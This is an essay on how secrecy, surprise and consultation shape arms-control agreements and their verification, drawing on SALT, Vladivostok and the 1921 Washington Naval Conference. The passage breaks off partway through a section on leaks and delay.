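# Secrecy and surprise in arms-control negotiation and their effect on verifiable agreements

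## What secrecy and surprise mean in arms-control negotiation

In arms control, rival states agree to limit the weapons they build, hold or use. Wheeler (2006), in *International Security Negotiations*, a history of American nuclear talks with Moscow, says the most widely accepted definition comes from the strategists Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin. In the early 1960s, they defined arms control as military cooperation between potential enemies to make war less likely, less violent if it comes, and less costly to prepare for. This cooperation can take the form of a treaty with long technical annexes, an informal protocol, or a promise one government makes on its own.

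Governments sometimes spend years preparing an arms-control position and clear it with ministries, legislators and allies before committing to it. At other times, a leader and a few advisers settle the matter privately, at a summit, or through a surprise announcement. Diplomats have argued since at least the First World War about whether secrecy and surprise lead to worse agreements or to agreements that committees would have blocked.

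### How governments usually make an agreement

Arms-control negotiation ordinarily begins with a government's own agencies agreeing on a position. The Foreign Service Journal (2009) describes American arms control as inevitably a joint effort of several agencies, with the National Security Council and the White House doing the final coordination. For 38 years the United States also had a dedicated agency, the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, which the Kennedy administration and a group of senators created in 1961. The Soviet Union had a "Big Five" of senior decision-making bodies and a "Little Five" that coordinated between ministries. CNA (2024), an American research organisation, sees no comparable process for arms control in Russia today. Legis1 (2026) reports that the US State Department is merging its arms-control and nonproliferation bureaus and cutting roughly 22 per cent of the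 staff in that part of the department. With fewer people to consult, a leader may now skip this step without intending to.

Wheeler remarks that the hardest bargaining is sometimes with one's own agencies and with Congress, which helps explain why leaders bypass them. By doing so, leaders mostly risk missing details. In 1933 George Kennan, then a junior American consular official in Riga, spent several weeks reading Moscow's commercial treaties with other governments and reported to Washington on wording that experience had shown to be unsafe. That November the Roosevelt administration accepted the same type of wording, without challenge, in its agreement to recognise the Soviet government. Kennan suspected that the administration wanted a package that would meet little opposition at home. Although the agreement did not concern weapons, it shows that expert advice can reach the capital in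 time and still have no effect.

Once ministries have agreed a position, a delegation of diplomats, officers and technical specialists meets its counterpart to draft a text. The delegations' notes, drafts and cables form the negotiating record, which both governments consult when they disagree about what a clause means. Leaders can bypass the delegations by using a back channel, a private line between themselves or their envoys. The record may then be thinner, and fewer people will know what is in it.

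Signing a treaty does not yet bind anyone. In the United States, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Arms Control and Nonproliferation* (2025), the president sends the signed treaty to the Senate with an analysis by the secretary of state. The Foreign Relations Committee can report it to the full Senate or leave it on the calendar indefinitely. Approval takes two-thirds of the senators present, and they may attach conditions. If a condition changes the parties' obligations to each other, the president has to take it back to the other side. The Senate's power to withhold approval can affect how well a treaty works. American and Soviet leaders signed two treaties limiting underground nuclear explosions in 1974 and 1976, but the Senate approved neither until the two governments had added verification protocols in 1990.

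Presidents can make some arms-control agreements without the two-thirds Senate vote that a treaty requires. American law allows a commitment to reduce or limit armed forces to be made by legislation instead, and Congress approved the 1972 Interim Agreement on strategic missiles by joint resolution. The 1963 agreement on a hot line to Moscow was an executive agreement, which needs no vote. Other texts, such as the 1986 Stockholm Document on military confidence-building in Europe, never went to Congress because the executive branch regarded them as "politically binding" but not legally binding.

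After a treaty enters into force, the parties exchange data on what they hold, and inspectors visit to check the data. A government can also skip this stage by announcing a commitment and leaving verification to later talks that may never happen.

### Closed, improvised and surprise decisions

The term "secret diplomacy" covers several practices that need not occur together. One is closed decision-making, in which a small group sets a negotiating position without the officials, legislators or allies who would normally have a say. During the strategic arms talks of the early 1970s (SALT I), for example, Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, settled points with the Soviet ambassador through a back channel while the official American delegation was negotiating elsewhere.

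Improvised negotiation means settling terms that no staff has studied beforehand. At Reykjavik in 1986 Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev discussed abolishing all their nuclear weapons, a step that American staffs had not worked through.

A surprise is a proposal or commitment that comes without warning to those it affects, whether the other side, allies or members of one's own government. In 1921, for example, the American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, opened a naval conference in Washington by naming the warships he wanted the United States, Britain and Japan to scrap.

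Hughes surprised his audience, but he cannot have been improvising, because his list of ships had to be prepared in advance. A small group can also spend months on a position and then pass it to an ordinary delegation, which makes the decision closed but neither improvised nor sudden. These distinctions matter when an agreement fails. If it fails because nobody had counted the weapons, the fault lies in improvisation, and a closed group would have avoided it by counting them. If it fails because an ally whose territory it affected refuses to cooperate, more preparation by the same closed group would not have helped much. The remedy is consultation, which means giving officials, experts, legislators or allies the chance to object before the commitment is made.

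### Secret from whom

*Diplomacy*, by the British diplomat Harold Nicolson (1939), gives examples of secrets kept from very different groups. The French and Russian publics did not know the terms of an alliance that could commit them to war. Edward Grey, Britain's foreign secretary before 1914, made promises that most of his own Cabinet did not know about. At the Paris peace conference of 1919, the great powers did not tell the minor powers about the stages of the talks, and they excluded Germany from the discussion altogether.

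Only victors dictating terms can exclude the other side completely. In an ordinary negotiation, a government mainly hides how far it is prepared to give way, and it can fail to keep even that secret. At the Yalta summit of 1945, Wheeler writes, Stalin had confidential information from at least one senior member of the American delegation about what the Americans intended to negotiate and how. A government may therefore keep its position secret from its own legislature but not from its adversary. A back channel does this by design, because the government talks to the adversary's envoy without its own experts present.

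### Secret talks and secret terms

In January 1918 President Woodrow Wilson opened his Fourteen Points, a programme for ending the First World War, with a demand for "open covenants of peace, openly arrived at". The following year he negotiated the Treaty of Versailles in his study with David Lloyd George and Georges Clemenceau, while an armed American marine kept out the experts and even Wilson's colleagues on the delegation. The covenant was open, because the great powers published the terms before submitting them for approval, but Nicolson thought few negotiations in history had been so secret.

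Nicolson argued that the public and Wilson had confused policy with negotiation by calling both "diplomacy". Policy is what a country commits itself to, and in a democracy the Cabinet should decide it with the approval of elected representatives. Negotiation carries out that policy, and he wanted to leave it to professionals working in private.

Nicolson was a little unfair to Wilson. In October 1918 the president's envoy in Europe, Edward House, asked the journalists Frank Cobb and Walter Lippmann for a commentary on the Fourteen Points. House's telegram containing the commentary, *The Special Representative (House) to the Secretary of State* (1918), records that Wilson had already told the Senate that the phrase "open covenants of peace, openly arrived at" did not rule out confidential talks on delicate matters. On Cobb and Lippmann's reading, nothing that happened in such talks would bind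 anyone unless it appeared in the published text. Nicolson drew a similar distinction twenty years later.

Two changes after the First World War gave the idea of open covenants some force. Article 18 of the League of Nations Covenant made a member's treaty binding only once the League had registered it. Ratification, which in Europe had been little more than a formality, became a real vote, and Britain's first Labour government required treaties needing ratification to be laid before the House of Commons for at least 21 days. Nicolson considered the change in ratification a great gain for open covenants but a serious handicap in bargaining, because a negotiator could no longer guarantee that his own country would accept what he had offered. American negotiators had already faced this problem when the Senate rejected the Treaty of Versailles.

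In arms control, the line between policy and negotiation is harder to draw than Nicolson's scheme suggests. The number of missiles each side may keep is clearly policy. But how the text defines a launcher, or which buildings an inspector may enter, can determine whether that limit has any real effect, even though these look like drafting matters. If a Cabinet approves the number but learns of the definition only after signature, it has decided only part of the policy.

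### What verification involves

Verification is the set of procedures each party uses to check that the others are keeping an agreement, though these procedures do not provide certainty. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* (2011), the United States has called a treaty effectively verifiable when it was confident of detecting a militarily significant violation in time to respond and offset the threat. A hidden factory that could double a force within months would be such a violation, but a single hidden missile might not be.

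Much of the information comes from national technical means, a state's own satellites, radars and other sensors operating from outside the other state's territory. SIPRI's *Verification*, a study from the Stockholm peace research institute, traces the phrase to the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which limited American and Soviet missile defences. Satellites can find missile silos and submarines in port, but they are much worse at showing how many warheads a missile carries. New START, the 2010 treaty on American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, had gone almost three years without inspections by January 2023, when the State Department could say only that Russia was "likely" under the treaty's warhead limit.

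On-site inspection fills part of that gap by sending inspectors to the places where a state builds, keeps or destroys the items a treaty limits. *Coming to Terms with Security*, a handbook from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), lists the tools of the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty: national technical means, data exchanges, restrictions on where missiles could be, inspections, and continuous monitoring at the gates of a production plant. Treaties between Washington and Moscow also set up consultative bodies where the two sides could raise doubts about what they had seen, according to UNIDIR's *Monitoring, Verification, & Compliance Resolution in Arms Control* (2019).

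All of these depend on a baseline, the agreed count of what each party holds when the limits take effect. An inspector who finds forty missiles at a base learns very little unless the owner has declared how many should be there. Negotiators must either settle the baseline before signing or specify in the text how the parties will establish it. Both take time and specialists, which hurried or closed talks tend to lack. Public promises can also leave essential terms undefined. Wilson's fourth point called for "adequate guarantees" that states would reduce their armaments, and Cobb and Lippmann conceded that nobody had determined what the guarantees should be.

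Monitoring good enough to prove a state's compliance may also reveal information that its enemies could exploit. This is known as the transparency–security trade-off. CNAS's *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), a Washington think tank's survey of past attempts at arms control, gives it as one reason states are reluctant to accept any verification.

### Judging the results

An agreement can do well or badly on content, verifiability and durability. Content is what the parties limit and how precisely they limit it. New START did well on content because it limited each country to 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed delivery systems (Arms Control Association, *Questions for Trump and Putin on Reducing Nuclear Dangers*, 2025). A pledge to "work towards" fewer weapons would do badly because no count could show a breach.

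Verifiability is whether the other parties would notice a breach in time to do something about it. It can change while an agreement's terms stay the same. When Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation in New START in February 2023, his foreign ministry said Russia would keep to the numerical limits but would take no part in inspections, data notifications or consultative meetings. A senior State Department official later said American intelligence could still confirm that Russia had not exceeded the limits at the end of 2023, though with less confidence than the treaty's procedures would have given.

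Durability is how long the parties keep to an agreement, including through changes of government. The duration written into a treaty is a poor guide to its durability. The ABM and INF treaties had unlimited duration, but the United States left them in 2002 and 2019. New START ran to the end of its fixed term in February 2026, though without full Russian participation for the last three years. A durable treaty is not necessarily well negotiated, because two governments may keep a badly drafted one for decades if neither wants the weapons it forbids.

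Writers and officials disagree about how closed, improvised and surprise decisions affect an arms-control agreement. Defenders of closed talks and surprise argue that a small group can reach terms that ministries, legislators or allies would have blocked or weakened. Those who favour consultation answer that the people left out would often have spotted a loose definition or a missing inspection right, and that they have less reason to uphold a commitment they had no part in. A third view is that procedure matters much less than what the parties want from the agreement and what their monitoring can detect. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) sorts the parties' aims into disarmament, stability and military advantage.

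## The case for closed talks and surprise

Two governments can both want a limit on weapons and still fail to agree on one. Neither leader may want to offer the first concession, ministries at home can block a compromise, and a rival that hears a limit is coming may build faster to enter the agreement with more weapons. Defenders of closed talks and surprise argue that openness makes these problems worse, though a good reason for talking in private may not justify surprising the other side with a proposal.

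### Making concessions in private

Weisiger (2024) writes in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* that governments weigh the shared benefits of an arms-control deal against their wish for the best possible terms. A government that seems eager to negotiate invites the other to demand more. If an American president sought talks with Russia, Moscow might ask for concessions over Ukraine in return, and a faction in Congress would probably argue that no concession was worth making. A private approach lowers this risk, because a leader can find out whether the other side is interested and drop the idea if it is not. Weisiger instead suggests that third states and international organisations press for talks, so that neither rival has to take the lead.

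Kissinger ran the best-known channel of this kind with Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador, whom he usually met in the Map Room of the White House. His *Foreword to Soviet-American Relations*, which introduces both men's records, describes sessions of "thinking out loud" that let Soviet leaders study American ideas before facing a specific proposal. Detailed bargaining began in January 1971. That May, they settled a question that had held up SALT I by agreeing that their governments would negotiate limits on defensive and offensive weapons at the same time.

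Historians disagree about how much the personal relationship mattered. Stackhouse's *Détente or Razryadka?* (2013) draws on transcripts of the two men's telephone calls and credits much of the period's progress to the empathy and trust between them. Paulauskas's *Moscow on the Potomac* (2012), a study of the Soviet embassy, agrees that personal diplomacy helped in the first years but concludes that such diplomacy could not guarantee a lasting improvement.

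Stasavage (2004), in *Open-door or closed-door?*, used game theory to explain why negotiators might concede more in private. In his model, a negotiator bargains for people at home who are unsure whether he shares their aims. If they can watch every offer, he has a reason to posture by rejecting reasonable compromises, which makes him look loyal. If they see only the final agreement, posturing gains him much less. But secrecy also makes it harder to catch a negotiator who has other aims. Stasavage's evidence comes from eighteenth-century disputes about publicity in national parliaments and a more recent one about opening the deliberations of the European Council of Ministers, so it does not show how large the effect is in arms control.

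Fingleton and Raith, in *Open Covenants, Privately Arrived At*, reached a similar result from a different assumption. In their model, the people at home doubt the negotiator's skill at judging what the other side will accept. When they can watch him, a less skilled negotiator bargains more aggressively to hide his weakness.

These predictions depend on what constituents can do. In *Open- versus closed-door negotiations*, a rival model, constituents who watch the talks can also end them after the other side has rejected an offer. A foreign negotiator who knows this rejects fewer offers, so the home negotiator can ask for more. Even when the talks are closed, constituents in that model must still approve the final agreement, much as the US Senate does with a treaty. The case for closed doors in these models therefore supports private negotiation, as Nicolson wanted, but not secret terms.

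Privacy can also help a leader while harming his country. Malis and Smith (2021) modelled a leader who wants a diplomatic visit for the prestige it brings him at home and can offer a policy concession in return. Such trades become possible when outsiders can see the visit but not the bargaining, and in the model they always benefit the foreign power. Defenders of private talks can cite legislative review of treaties as a safeguard, but review will reveal the concession only if the talks produce a treaty and the concession is in it.

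Kurizaki (2007), in *Efficient Secrecy*, made a related argument about threats. Earlier theorists had held that a leader should threaten in public, because backing down would then hurt him at home and the adversary would know it. Kurizaki added that the leader who receives the threat has an audience too, and may pay a price for giving in. Some simple numbers, which are not Kurizaki's, show how this can favour secrecy:

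- War would cost the threatened leader 10, and conceding would cost him 4.
- If the threat is public, he is sure it is genuine, so refusing costs 10. Conceding costs 4 plus whatever penalty his own public imposes. If the penalty is 7, conceding costs 11, and he refuses.
- If the threat is private, he thinks it only 50 per cent likely to be genuine, so refusing has an expected cost of 5. Conceding quietly still costs 4, so he concedes.

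The private threat works even though the threatened party finds it less believable than a public one. Trager (2024), in *How the scope of a demand conveys resolve*, summarises Kurizaki as showing only that the threatened party can believe a private threat might be real.

A leader who yields in a crisis may have to do so only once, but a leader who accepts an arms limit has to keep dismantling weapons for years in front of his own officers. Secrecy can protect him only until he has decided. Once he is carrying out the decision, though, he can point to what the other side is dismantling in return.

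Katagiri and Min, two political scientists who wrote about the prospect of direct talks between Donald Trump and Kim Jong Un, warn that talks started by leaders are less likely to stay private than talks started by lower-level officials. Leaders then have an audience and start posturing. The argument for private talks is therefore a much stronger case for a quiet channel between envoys than for an improvised summit.

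### Getting past the ministries

Kissinger writes that Nixon was "impatient with the complexities of interdepartmental clearances" and saw them as obstacles to breakthroughs. Part of the problem is that each additional veto makes approval less likely. If six agencies can each veto a compromise, and each independently has a 90 per cent chance of accepting it, all six will accept it only 53 per cent of the time (0.9⁶ ≈ 0.53). Officials who want an agreement to survive will tend to remove whatever any agency dislikes, which is often a limit on that agency's own weapons.

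In 1921, for example, the US State Department needed a position for a conference on naval limits, and the Navy's General Board, a panel of senior officers, recommended one. According to *On the General Board of the Navy, Admiral Hilary Jones*, a Kansas State University lecture on the naval talks of the period, the board wanted the three main powers to go on completing large warships until the American and British battle fleets reached 1,000,000 tons each and the Japanese fleet 600,000. That limit allowed a great deal of building. Secretary of State Hughes eventually proposed ceilings half as high.

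Ministries know things that a small group does not, as Kissinger concedes in his own defence. He denies that he negotiated without expert support. Interdepartmental groups prepared the options, and the Verification Panel, which worked out arms-control positions, met more than fifty times in Nixon's first term. By his estimate, the regular system conducted at least 90 per cent of the SALT negotiations. The channel was used when the two governments, or the American agencies, were deadlocked, and Nixon then chose among options that the staff had already studied. If this account is accurate, it supports closed decision-making backed by thorough preparation, not improvisation. But Kissinger is an interested party, as he half admits when he repeats Dean Acheson's remark that nobody comes out second best in his own memorandum of a conversation.

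Kissinger's more damaging admission is that the channel worked best while the bureaucracy did not know about it. Officials then moved towards positions they thought feasible, because nobody wanted the blame for a failure. Once they learned that Kissinger would break any deadlock, they took up the most extreme version of their department's view and left him to make the concessions. On this account, an agency's willingness to compromise depends on whether it expects to be responsible for the result, whereas the arithmetic of six vetoes treats that willingness as fixed. Bypassing the agencies can therefore make them more obstructive. Kissinger says the channel was already breaking down by the start of Nixon's second term, and he calls the arrangement "not a precedent for the future". A defender can still argue that leaders should use such a channel rarely, when the potential gain is large enough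 to justify damaging the ordinary process.

### Saving surprise for high stakes

*The Rational Timing of Surprise* (Axelrod 1979) analyzes when to use something that may not work twice, such as a double agent or a broken enemy code. Using it risks exposing it, but if its owner waits, the enemy may discover it anyway. Axelrod illustrated the choice with a dice game, and his figures fit one in which each roll costs $3.50 and the player can stop after any roll and collect $3 for every spot showing. On average, a player who always stops at the first roll makes $7, one who holds out for a three or better makes $8.25, and one who holds out for a six loses $3 because he pays for too many rolls.

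Axelrod and Iliev (2014), in *Timing of cyber conflict*, restated the model for software vulnerabilities. The owner sets a threshold and uses the resource only when the stakes reach it. Let q be the chance that they do so in a given year, and g the average gain when they do. The resource survives a year of use with probability a, which they call its stealth, and a year without use with probability p, its persistence. If w is the value today of a dollar next year, the resource is worth

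V = qg / [1 − wp + qw(p − a)]

and the best threshold is the one that makes V largest. In one of their examples the stakes are equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 6, w is 0.9 and stealth is half of persistence. With a persistence of 0.1, the owner should use the resource at once, whatever the stakes. With a persistence of 1, he should wait for a 4. Waiting also makes more sense when use is likely to destroy the resource and when rare events matter far more than ordinary ones.

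A secret proposal has some of these properties. A leader who has surprised a rival once will find it harder to do so again, and a few negotiations matter far more than the rest. Both facts favour saving surprise for a major occasion. But proposals leak, usually more so when more people know about them, so a leader should not hold one back for long. The model thus gives some support to preparing a proposal in a small group shortly before an important conference.

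Wartime deception doesn't require the deceived general's consent, but a surprising offer in a negotiation succeeds only if the other government accepts it and then complies for years. Axelrod notes in a footnote that, in relationships short of total conflict, deception makes the parties less trusting and more hostile. He also takes the stakes as given, whereas a dramatic offer can raise them by making the public expect a result. For arms-control treaties, he suggests designing the stages so that no party ever gains by surprising the others.

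A surprise offer can still be honest. If it states truthfully what a government is willing to give up, the other side learns something new. The remaining danger is that the leader misjudges the response. Axelrod warned that leaders may be overconfident about predicting their opponents just when the stakes get large, which is also when they should use surprise according to his model.

### The rush to build before a limit

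Advance warning can increase the number of weapons an agreement must cover. Suppose a state has S missile launchers and normally adds b per month, and talks last T months. It would normally have S + bT launchers when the talks end. But if it expects the treaty to base its allowance on what it holds on the day of signature, it has a reason to build faster. If it builds r times as fast, it will have S + rbT launchers, which raises the baseline by (r − 1)bT.

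Suppose a state has 200 launchers, normally adds 5 a month, and doubles that rate during 18 months of talks. It finishes with 380 launchers, 90 more than it would have had at its normal rate. If the treaty then requires everyone to cut by a quarter, the state keeps 285 launchers, which is 85 more than it had when the talks began.

Surprise helps by reducing T, the time between the proposal of a freeze and its start. If a government proposes a freeze and the others accept it the same day, T is zero and nobody can rush to build weapons first. This rarely happens, because the others normally want to negotiate, which gives them time to rush once they hear the proposal.

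A back-dated baseline deals with the problem more directly. The treaty counts what each party held on the day the talks began, or earlier, and requires the parties to scrap anything they have added since. In the example, 200 launchers would count, and the 180 built during the talks would have to be scrapped. Building them would cost money without increasing the allowance. The talks could then last as long as necessary, and negotiators could consult widely without increasing the baseline.

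Back-dating a limit therefore weakens the argument that surprise is needed to prevent a rush to build. Defenders of surprise can answer that someone must still choose the date before the rival starts building, and keep it secret at least until the announcement. Both sides also need a reliable record of what existed on that date, which is fairly easy to establish for battleships but much harder for mobile missiles, or for computer chips that companies buy ahead of a limit. Even with a back-dated limit, a government still has a reason to build because the talks may fail.

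### The Washington Naval Conference

Through the 1920s, commentators treated the Washington Naval Conference as proof that boldness could produce disarmament. The United States, Britain and Japan had come out of the First World War with expensive programmes to build battleships and battle cruisers. On 8 July 1921, the State Department asked Britain, France, Italy and Japan whether they would attend a conference on limiting armaments. They therefore had four months' notice that some limit might be coming, but did not know what Secretary of State Charles Evans Hughes would propose.

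After rejecting the General Board's figures, Hughes worked with a small group that included Theodore Roosevelt Jr., the assistant secretary of the navy, and William Pratt, a senior captain from the board itself, on a plan to stop building at once. Dickinson College's *Washington Naval Conference* (2020) describes how Hughes kept naval officers on board but not in control, and kept the proposals secret until the conference opened. He excluded most of the Navy and every foreign government from the decision, but he brought in senators whose support he would need. The American delegation included Henry Cabot Lodge, who had led the opposition to the Treaty of Versailles, and Oscar Underwood, the leading Senate Democrat.

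On 12 November 1921 the delegates expected a speech of welcome. Instead, as The National Interest's *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later* recounts, Hughes named the ships he wanted each navy to give up. He proposed that the navies stop building capital ships for ten years and scrap 66 finished or unfinished ones, totaling almost 1.9 million tons. The United States would give up 30 ships and about 846,000 tons, more than either of the other two navies. Members of Congress and about 400 journalists were in the hall. Two days later Lodge presented the speech and the proposal to the Senate, which had them printed as *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1921).

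The ceilings in the final treaty were close to those in the speech, for which The Spectator (1921) gave the main figures that week:

| | Capital ships left under the proposal | Proposed ceiling (tons) | Treaty ceiling (tons) |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 18 | 500,000 | 525,000 |
| Britain | 22 | 500,000 | 525,000 |
| Japan | 10 | 300,000 | 315,000 |
| France | left for later discussion | left for later discussion | 175,000 |
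| Italy | left for later discussion | left for later discussion | 175,000 |

This gave the three largest navies a ratio of 5:5:3. Kurizaki's argument does not explain Hughes's success, because Hughes made his offer as publicly as he could. Publicity makes it harder for a government to give in to a threat, since its own people will see it yielding, but it also makes an offer to scrap one's own ships harder to refuse. Hughes needed secrecy until he spoke and publicity afterwards. According to Sami (2022), he later told reporters that his most difficult task had been keeping in proper contact with public opinion without arousing suspicion or revealing secrets.

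The American plan, as printed in the Omaha Bee (1921), also back-dated its count of each navy's submarine tonnage to 11 November, the day before the speech. The list of capital ships that each navy could keep had the same effect, since a navy could not keep an unlisted ship, however quickly a shipyard finished it.

Four months' notice was enough time to finish a battleship already under construction, though not to build a new one. Japan had commissioned the *Mutsu*, which schoolchildren had helped to pay for, in October 1921. Hughes listed it for scrapping as unfinished, but the Japanese delegation refused to give it up. In the eventual bargain, Japan kept the *Mutsu* and scrapped an older ship, the United States completed two more battleships, and Britain gained the right to build two new ones. Most of the increase in the ceilings came from this exchange.

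Hughes had help from codebreakers as well as the advantage of surprise. Japan wanted 70 per cent of the American tonnage, not 60. A codebreaking office under Herbert Yardley was reading the Japanese government's cables to its delegates, and in late November it deciphered an instruction to try for 65 per cent and, if necessary, accept 60 in return for a freeze on fortifications in the Pacific. Hughes held out for 60 and got it in December, with a clause limiting fortifications. Yardley revealed the operation in his 1931 book, *The American Black Chamber*. The 5:5:3 ratio is therefore poor evidence for the power of a dramatic opening, because Hughes knew Japan's fallback position, although he might have won the ratio without knowing it.

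The five powers signed the treaty on 6 February 1922. *Foreign Relations of the United States* (1922) records that the Senate approved it on 29 March, but the governments did not deposit their ratifications until August 1923. Including Senators Lodge and Underwood in the American delegation had probably helped win the Senate's approval. Wilson had taken no senators to Paris, and the Senate rejected the Treaty of Versailles.

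The treaty did not provide for inspections or set up a body to hear complaints. It named the ships each navy could keep and required the others to be made unfit for war within six months and fully scrapped within eighteen. A government replacing an old ship had to tell the other governments which ship it was replacing, when it had authorised the new one and laid its keel, and how large the new ship would be. This was enough for counting battleships, which took years to build in shipyards that foreign naval attachés could watch. It was less reliable for checking a ship's weight. The treaty limited cruisers to 10,000 tons each, and the Italian cruiser *Gorizia* was well over this. The British found out in 1936, when an explosion on board forced it into dock at Gibraltar.

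The treaty also left a large gap in coverage. Hughes had proposed total limits for cruisers, destroyers and submarines as well, but France would not accept them. The final text capped the total tonnage of capital ships and aircraft carriers only, and navies began competing in cruisers. In 1927 the United States proposed at Geneva to extend the 5:5:3 ratio to the smaller ships, but the talks failed in an atmosphere Time described as "tense with Anglo-U. S. suspicion and discord". A surprise offer had settled the question that Hughes had prepared in most detail, but the classes on which he met resistance took eight more years of ordinary negotiation, until the three main naval powers agreed on limits at the London conference of 1930.

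Naval officers in several countries disliked the treaty from the start. They argued that the size of a fleet should depend on the threats it faced rather than on a ratio that politicians had fixed for financial and domestic political reasons. In Japan, officers who resented the 60 per cent share gained influence in the early 1930s. The treaty allowed any party to leave at the end of 1936 if it gave two years' notice. Japan gave notice on 29 December 1934, and the treaty ended for all five powers on 31 December 1936.

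## The case for consultation

People who favour consultation think it does more for a treaty than surprise does. Specialists notice errors that a leader misses, legislators are readier to approve terms they had a say in, and the other side needs time to study an offer. Even Charles Evans Hughes, who surprised the Washington conference in 1921, had consulted a senior naval captain and brought two senators onto his delegation. Supporters of consultation usually cite two American proposals to Moscow, Dwight Eisenhower's in 1955 and Jimmy Carter's in 1977, as examples of what goes wrong without it.

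### Errors that a small group can miss

In *The Case for Multiple Advocacy in Making Foreign Policy*, George (1972) proposed making use of the policy disagreements that government agencies already have. Under his system of "multiple advocacy", the president makes sure that somebody argues for each serious option, helps advocates who have fewer resources than others, and looks for breakdowns in the process before they can distort his choice. For example, if the State Department wanted to limit a type of missile, but only the Defense Department had engineers who could judge whether satellites could count those missiles, the president would find engineers to help the State Department.

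Someone has to run this debate without taking sides. George gave that job to the national security adviser, and Moens later examined the role during the Carter years in *The multiple advocacy strategy and the role of the custodian*.

In *Victims of Groupthink*, published the same year, the psychologist Irving Janis argued that members of a small, friendly group around a leader tend to keep their doubts to themselves and take each other's silence for agreement. His main example was the 1961 decision to land Cuban exiles at the Bay of Pigs, when an aide who had objected in writing said little in the meetings. Janis recommended that leaders withhold their own preference at first, bring in outside experts, and hold another meeting to air doubts before making a decision final. He chose cases whose outcomes he already knew, so they are more useful for illustrating the danger than for measuring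 it.

The Vladivostok accord shows how an error of this kind can hold up a treaty. In November 1974 President Gerald Ford and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, agreed on the outline of SALT II, which was to replace the 1972 Interim Agreement. Each country could have 2,400 long-range missile launchers and heavy bombers. Up to 1,320 of the missiles could be MIRVed, meaning they carried several warheads for separate targets. Air-to-surface missiles with a range above 600 kilometres would count towards the 2,400 if heavy bombers carried them. The accord left unclear whether "missiles" here included cruise missiles, which fly like small pilotless aircraft, or only ballistic ones.

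The Defense Department's *SALT II*, an official history, records that Kissinger told colleagues a week later about a 600-kilometre ceiling on air- and sea-launched cruise missiles. The United States soon took the position that the limit applied only to ballistic missiles. Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet foreign minister, rejected this reading, and the two governments were still arguing about it in 1977.

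More meetings might not have caught the ambiguity. Ford's advisers had met repeatedly that autumn, but they argued mostly about how much weight Soviet missiles could carry. After the summit they mentioned cruise missiles and verification only in passing. George's proposal fits this case better than a general call for wider consultation, because Ford lacked an adviser whose job was to press the neglected question.

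George's evidence came mostly from crises and alliance policy. In his *Rejoinder to "Comment" by I. M. Destler* (1972), he listed the 1954 Indochina crisis, a plan for a shared NATO nuclear force and the Cuban missile crisis as cases in which multiple advocacy had been useful. None was a negotiation over a treaty text. *Harnessing Conflict in Foreign Policy Making*, which reviewed three decades of later research, also warned that conflict among advisers can become destructive.

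### What the ratifiers will accept

In "Diplomacy and Domestic Politics" (1988), the political scientist Robert Putnam described negotiation as a two-level game. A leader bargains at the same time with a foreign government and with the people at home who must approve the result. Putnam used the term "win-set" for all the deals that the people at home would approve. Two governments can reach an agreement that both will ratify only if their win-sets overlap.

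Suppose a treaty turns on how many inspections each side may make in a year:

- Of 100 American senators, 40 would accept a treaty with at least 4 inspections, another 30 want at least 10, and the remaining 30 want at least 16.
- Approval takes 67 votes, so the American win-set starts at 10.
- The Soviet leadership would accept any number up to 12.

A president who settles on 6 without consulting anyone gets 40 votes and loses the treaty, although 10, 11 or 12 would have passed in both capitals. Putnam called this "involuntary defection", in which a government breaks its word against its leader's intentions because it cannot get approval at home. If the Soviet limit were 8 instead of 12, the president would have learned from the senators not to sign anything yet. Consultation might also change the senators' minds. If specialists persuaded the middle group that satellites could do some of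 the inspectors' work, and that group then accepted 7, a deal at 7 or 8 would become possible.

Putnam's model also gives a leader a reason to keep quiet about these conversations. If Moscow knows that the Senate will reject anything below 10, the president can credibly refuse 6. But if Moscow also knows that 10 is enough, it has no reason to offer 12.

Senators helped shape the Vladivostok ceilings without taking part in the talks, because the negotiators expected to need their votes. In October 1974 Brezhnev offered Kissinger ceilings of 2,400 launchers for the Soviet Union and 2,200 for the United States. Kissinger saw little military harm in the difference, because American plans called for only 1,976. But after SALT I the Senate had asked for equal numbers in any later treaty, so he advised Ford to press for equality, and Brezhnev gave way.

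Giving a legislator a part in the process does not guarantee his support. Nixon let Senator Henry Jackson, the leading critic of SALT I, choose the general who represented the Joint Chiefs of Staff on the delegation, and Jackson chose Edward Rowny. In 1979 Rowny resigned to campaign against SALT II, and Jackson opposed it too.

### Treaties made by committee

George Bunn was the first general counsel of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency and helped to negotiate the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. His *Arms Control by Committee* (1992) describes how American agencies bargained with each other during negotiations with Moscow. The committees were slow, but officials who have argued over a clause know why it reads as it does and can explain it to senators and to the inspectors who will have to apply it.

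In SALT, the Verification Panel debated the options, and the National Security Council's staff then used agency papers to draft the president's decision, which became the delegation's instructions. Gerard Smith, who led the delegation in SALT I, argued in *Doubletalk* (1980) that a president should negotiate through this official process. Kissinger had kept Smith's delegation ignorant of parts of the back-channel talks. Smith objected that running two negotiations at once left the people who had to write the treaty unable to check its terms, and let Soviet officials play one set of Americans off against the other.

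Gromyko also praised the slow method in his 1977 talks with Secretary of State Cyrus Vance, according to the Soviet transcript, the Wilson Center's *Talks Between A.A.Gromyko and Cyrus Vance* (1977). He recalled that the two countries had discussed the Non-Proliferation Treaty for four years, first among experts and then at the political level. He had an interest in making this argument, because he was complaining that NATO had rejected one of his proposals without studying it, but the treaty he chose as his model is still in force.

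### Leaks, delay and weak compromises

Consultation creates a risk of leaks. Shortly before his inauguration, Carter asked the Joint Chiefs to imagine the smallest stable nuclear forces for both countries, and suggested 200 submarines each as an example. The story appeared in a newspaper column within 48 hours, according to his deputy national security adviser in the American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with David Aaron* (1986).

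Consultation also takes time. American officials began preparing for SALT II around mid-1972, and Carter and Brezhnev did not sign the treaty until June 1979. The agencies were not responsible for all of that delay, but James Schlesinger, the defense secretary under Nixon and Ford, complained that his department had to negotiate with the National Security Council as well as with the Russians.

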